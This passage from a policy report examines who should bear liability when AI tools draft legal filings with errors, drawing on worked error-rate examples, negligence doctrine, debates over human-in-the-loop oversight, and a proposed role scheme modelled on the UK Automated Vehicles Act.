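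The trade-off is better described as one between how easily a court can name someone as responsible and how much that person could have done to change the outcome. The person who signs off on the AI's work is easy to name, which makes her a convenient scapegoat. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge this risk and want courts to be cautious about holding the human solely liable.

One proposal is to divide liability as the House of Lords did in English asbestos cases. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the Lords made each employer liable for its share of the exposure, so one that accounted for 30% paid 30% of the damages. Parliament soon replaced that rule for mesothelioma, but it could still suit software. A court would need some way to measure how much the vendor, the firm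 and the lawyer had each added to the risk.

### One thousand filings

Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 court filings, 20 of which contain a serious error, and it flags 14 of those 20. Suppose also that a full check catches 90% of errors and a quick sign-off catches 20%.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors left | Who could have prevented the errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check of every filing | 18 | 2 | The lawyer, if she had the time and the sources |
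| Quick sign-off | 4 | 16 | Mainly the firm, since a full check would have caught about 14 of them |
| Full check of flagged filings only | About 13 | About 7 | The lawyer for about 1; the vendor and the firm for the 6 unflagged |
| Full check of a random 5%, before filing | About 1 | About 19 | Mainly the firm, which chose not to have the rest checked |

The vendor could have reduced the errors in every row by making a better tool. Who else could have reduced them depends on the row. When a lawyer signs off quickly despite having enough time, she is responsible for the errors she missed. If the firm gave her only two minutes, the firm is responsible for about 14 of the 16 errors, because she would probably have missed the other two even in a full check.

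When reviewers read only the flagged filings, no human was asked to look at 6 of the roughly 7 remaining errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI in public services, makes the same general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, not only on appointing competent reviewers. The vendor could have detected more of the six errors, and the firm could have had someone read the unflagged filings. A reader who catches 90% of errors would have caught about five of them. This estimate may be too optimistic, because an error that the software cannot recognise may also be hard for a person to spot.

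The 5% sample catches few errors but helps measure how often they occur. It contains 50 filings and, on average, one error, with about a 36% chance of containing none. If the auditor finds exactly one error, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to about 11%. After ten such batches with ten errors in total, the range narrows to roughly 1% to 4%. A firm therefore has to keep sampling for a while to get a useful estimate.

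Finding out how many errors the tool misses takes longer. Suppose it flags 100 filings and misses 6 errors among the other 900. A sample of 50 from those 900 has only about a 29% chance of including any of them.

#### When the full check is worth its cost

The same numbers can help a court decide whether the firm was careless. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the Learned Hand formula from American negligence law. Under this formula, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss (*B < P × L*).

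Suppose the full check takes an hour longer than the sign-off, costs $300 more, and prevents 14 more errors per 1,000 filings, so *P* is 1.4%. The firm is negligent to skip the full check if the average error costs its victim more than about $21,400 ($300 divided by 0.014). On that test, a firm could reasonably skip it for a routine letter but not for a motion that decides a large claim. A lawyer's duty to the court does not depend on this calculation, because a court can sanction a lawyer for a false citation that caused no loss.

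Htin also uses the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm for the least money. If 100 firms use the tool in the same way, it lets through 600 unflagged errors. The vendor might remove many of them with one improvement, while the firms would have to read 90,000 unflagged filings to find them.

### What the human is there to do

So far, this report has treated the human's job as preventing errors, but lawmakers also put people in the loop for other reasons. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons. The examples and the last column in the table below apply their list to legal work.

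| Purpose | Legal example | What the human needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A lawyer removes a false citation | Power to change the output, and the sources |
| Resilience | A clerk takes over when the system fails | The skill to work without it |
| Justification | A judge explains a sentence | Insight into the reasons |
| Dignity | A person hears what a defendant has to say | Time to listen |
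| Accountability | A named solicitor answers for the output | Power, information, judgment and time |
| Standing in | A form records that a human approved | Only to be present |
| Friction | A partner's approval slows down mass filing | Authority to delay |
| Protecting jobs | A rule keeps a human in a task that software could do | Only to be employed |
| Interface | A clerk enters a claimant's answers | Ability to use the system |

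A human overseer who suits one purpose may not suit another. A judge who can explain a risk score can provide justification, even if she cannot change the formula. Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge" for a person who is there only to take the blame, which requires no abilities. They want rule-makers to state which purpose the human serves, because otherwise nobody can tell whether that person has the right powers or whether the rule works.

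Michigan's system for detecting benefit fraud shows why merely having a human present is too low a standard. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations the system made without any human involvement were wrong. Of the accusations a human had reviewed, 44% were still wrong. Human review seems to have helped a great deal, but it failed as a way of protecting innocent people.

Stating the purpose of human oversight does not ensure that the reviewer can fulfil it. A firm can write "error correction" in its policy and still allow only two minutes to review each filing. Crootof and colleagues expect that no vendor will admit to wanting a "liability sponge", a human who is there to absorb blame. They suggest lighter regulation for organisations that describe the role honestly and fines for those that do not. A regulator would still need time records and override rates to check those descriptions.

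The purposes can also conflict, since a human judge may make a decision less accurate but easier for the losing side to accept. Crootof and colleagues cite research by Martin and Waldman, who found that people regarded a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though how the data had been gathered mattered far more. A court that keeps a judge for reasons of dignity should not assume that she also catches the software's errors.

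Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* reports that US bills requiring a human in the loop in particular sectors became a significant trend in 2025 and continued into 2026. Unions support these bills as protection against job losses. That is a legitimate purpose, but a rule written to protect a job may not give the worker the time or power to prevent errors.

### Making the institution answer

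Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, thinks lawmakers are wrong to rely on human overseers. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. He found little evidence that people could perform the oversight any of these policies required.

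Green argues that such policies fail to help and also do harm, because they make poor tools seem safe and shift blame to front-line staff. For example, Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors were responsible for its use.

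Green would make the institution justify the tool before anyone uses it, in two stages:

1. The agency writes a report showing that the tool suits the decision, that it is reliable, and that tests support any human oversight it plans. The tests would start with ordinary people in a laboratory and continue with the officials who would use the tool. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor them afterwards.
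2. The public or an elected body reviews the report and approves or rejects the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does this for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the council's approval.

How much a decision should rely on software depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. Software could mostly decide alone whether a cited case exists, if tests showed it was reliable. Sentencing needs a lot of discretion, so by default a human would decide without software, and could consider a software-generated score only if research showed that such scores improved sentencing.

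Green's proposal would make responsibility much clearer than a signature does, because someone at the top would have publicly approved the tool on stated evidence. Green would not excuse front-line staff entirely, but would judge them by whether the tool was fit for use and whether anyone could reasonably have overseen it.

Sterz and colleagues object to dismissing human oversight altogether. They point to cases where people caught a machine's errors, including a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which Green also cites. The evidence is mixed, and many failures of oversight come from bad conditions that an employer could improve. Sterz and colleagues disagree with Green less than it seems, since Green would allow human oversight wherever tests showed that it worked.

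Approval in advance cannot catch a particular false citation, so somebody may still have to read the filing. It can also become a formality. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) calls internal audit units necessary but not sufficient, and proposes adding outside inspectors and a central body to review the most important government systems. More reviewers bring more expertise, but responsibility can become diffuse again unless one of them has the final decision.

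Public approval does little to protect unpopular people. Voters might approve a risk score that treats defendants harshly, and their approval would then make the score harder to challenge, which is Green's own complaint about human oversight. A private law firm also has no public to vote on its tools, so its clients, insurers and regulator would have to demand the evidence instead.

### Legal roles for the vendor, the firm and the lawyer

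The UK's Automated Vehicles Act assigns duties to named roles, and a law for legal software could do the same. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that an authorisation must specify whether a feature needs a user-in-charge, how to switch it on and off, and where and when it can drive safely. The authorities can suspend, vary or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle no longer passes the test for it, according to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*.

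For a tool that drafts motions and flags its own doubts, the roles might look like this:

- The *vendor*, like the authorised self-driving entity, would apply for authorisation for a stated domain, such as motions to dismiss late claims in one state's courts. It would have to show how many errors the flags miss, keep measuring this after every update and report failures. It would answer to the regulator for unflagged errors within the domain.
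- The *firm* would keep the tool within its domain, give lawyers enough time to deal with flags, save the logs and sample the unflagged filings. If no lawyer was on call, it would need a licence, as the operator of a driverless taxi service does.
- The *lawyer*, like the user-in-charge, would not face sanctions for an unflagged error that she had no reason to notice. She would have to respond to flags within a set period, long enough to do the work, and would keep her other duties, such as telling the tool about the builder's written promise.

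In the example with flags, the lawyer would answer for the one error she was asked to check and missed. The vendor and the firm would answer for the other six. If the tool needed constant checking, it would fail the test for authorisation, and the lawyer would remain responsible for everything. The driving law does not require anyone to give a supervising driver better conditions, so a version for legal AI should require the firm to give the lawyer the time and sources to check.

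The client should not have to work out whose error it was. Following the UK's approach to automated-vehicle crashes, an insurer could pay the client first and then recover the money from the vendor, the firm or the lawyer. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that the government can also order a company that has broken its obligations to remedy harms as small as "inconvenience" or "annoyance". A similar rule for legal AI could cover the cost of refiling a motion.

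Courts can now hold the lawyer who signs a filing to a personal duty that she cannot pass on, so a judge who finds a false citation knows who is responsible. If lawyers had immunity for unflagged errors, courts would have to give up that duty for those errors, and lawyers would have less reason to look for them. A court might accept this for an error that nobody could easily see, but it has little reason to do so for an invented case, which takes a minute to look up.

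The scheme fits judges badly because they are already immune from damages claims. A judge who follows a bad risk score needs better information rather than more protection from liability. Banks found that overseeing such tools is too big a task for judges alone, so the court system would have to take the firm's role and have the power to stop all judges from using a score that proved unreliable.
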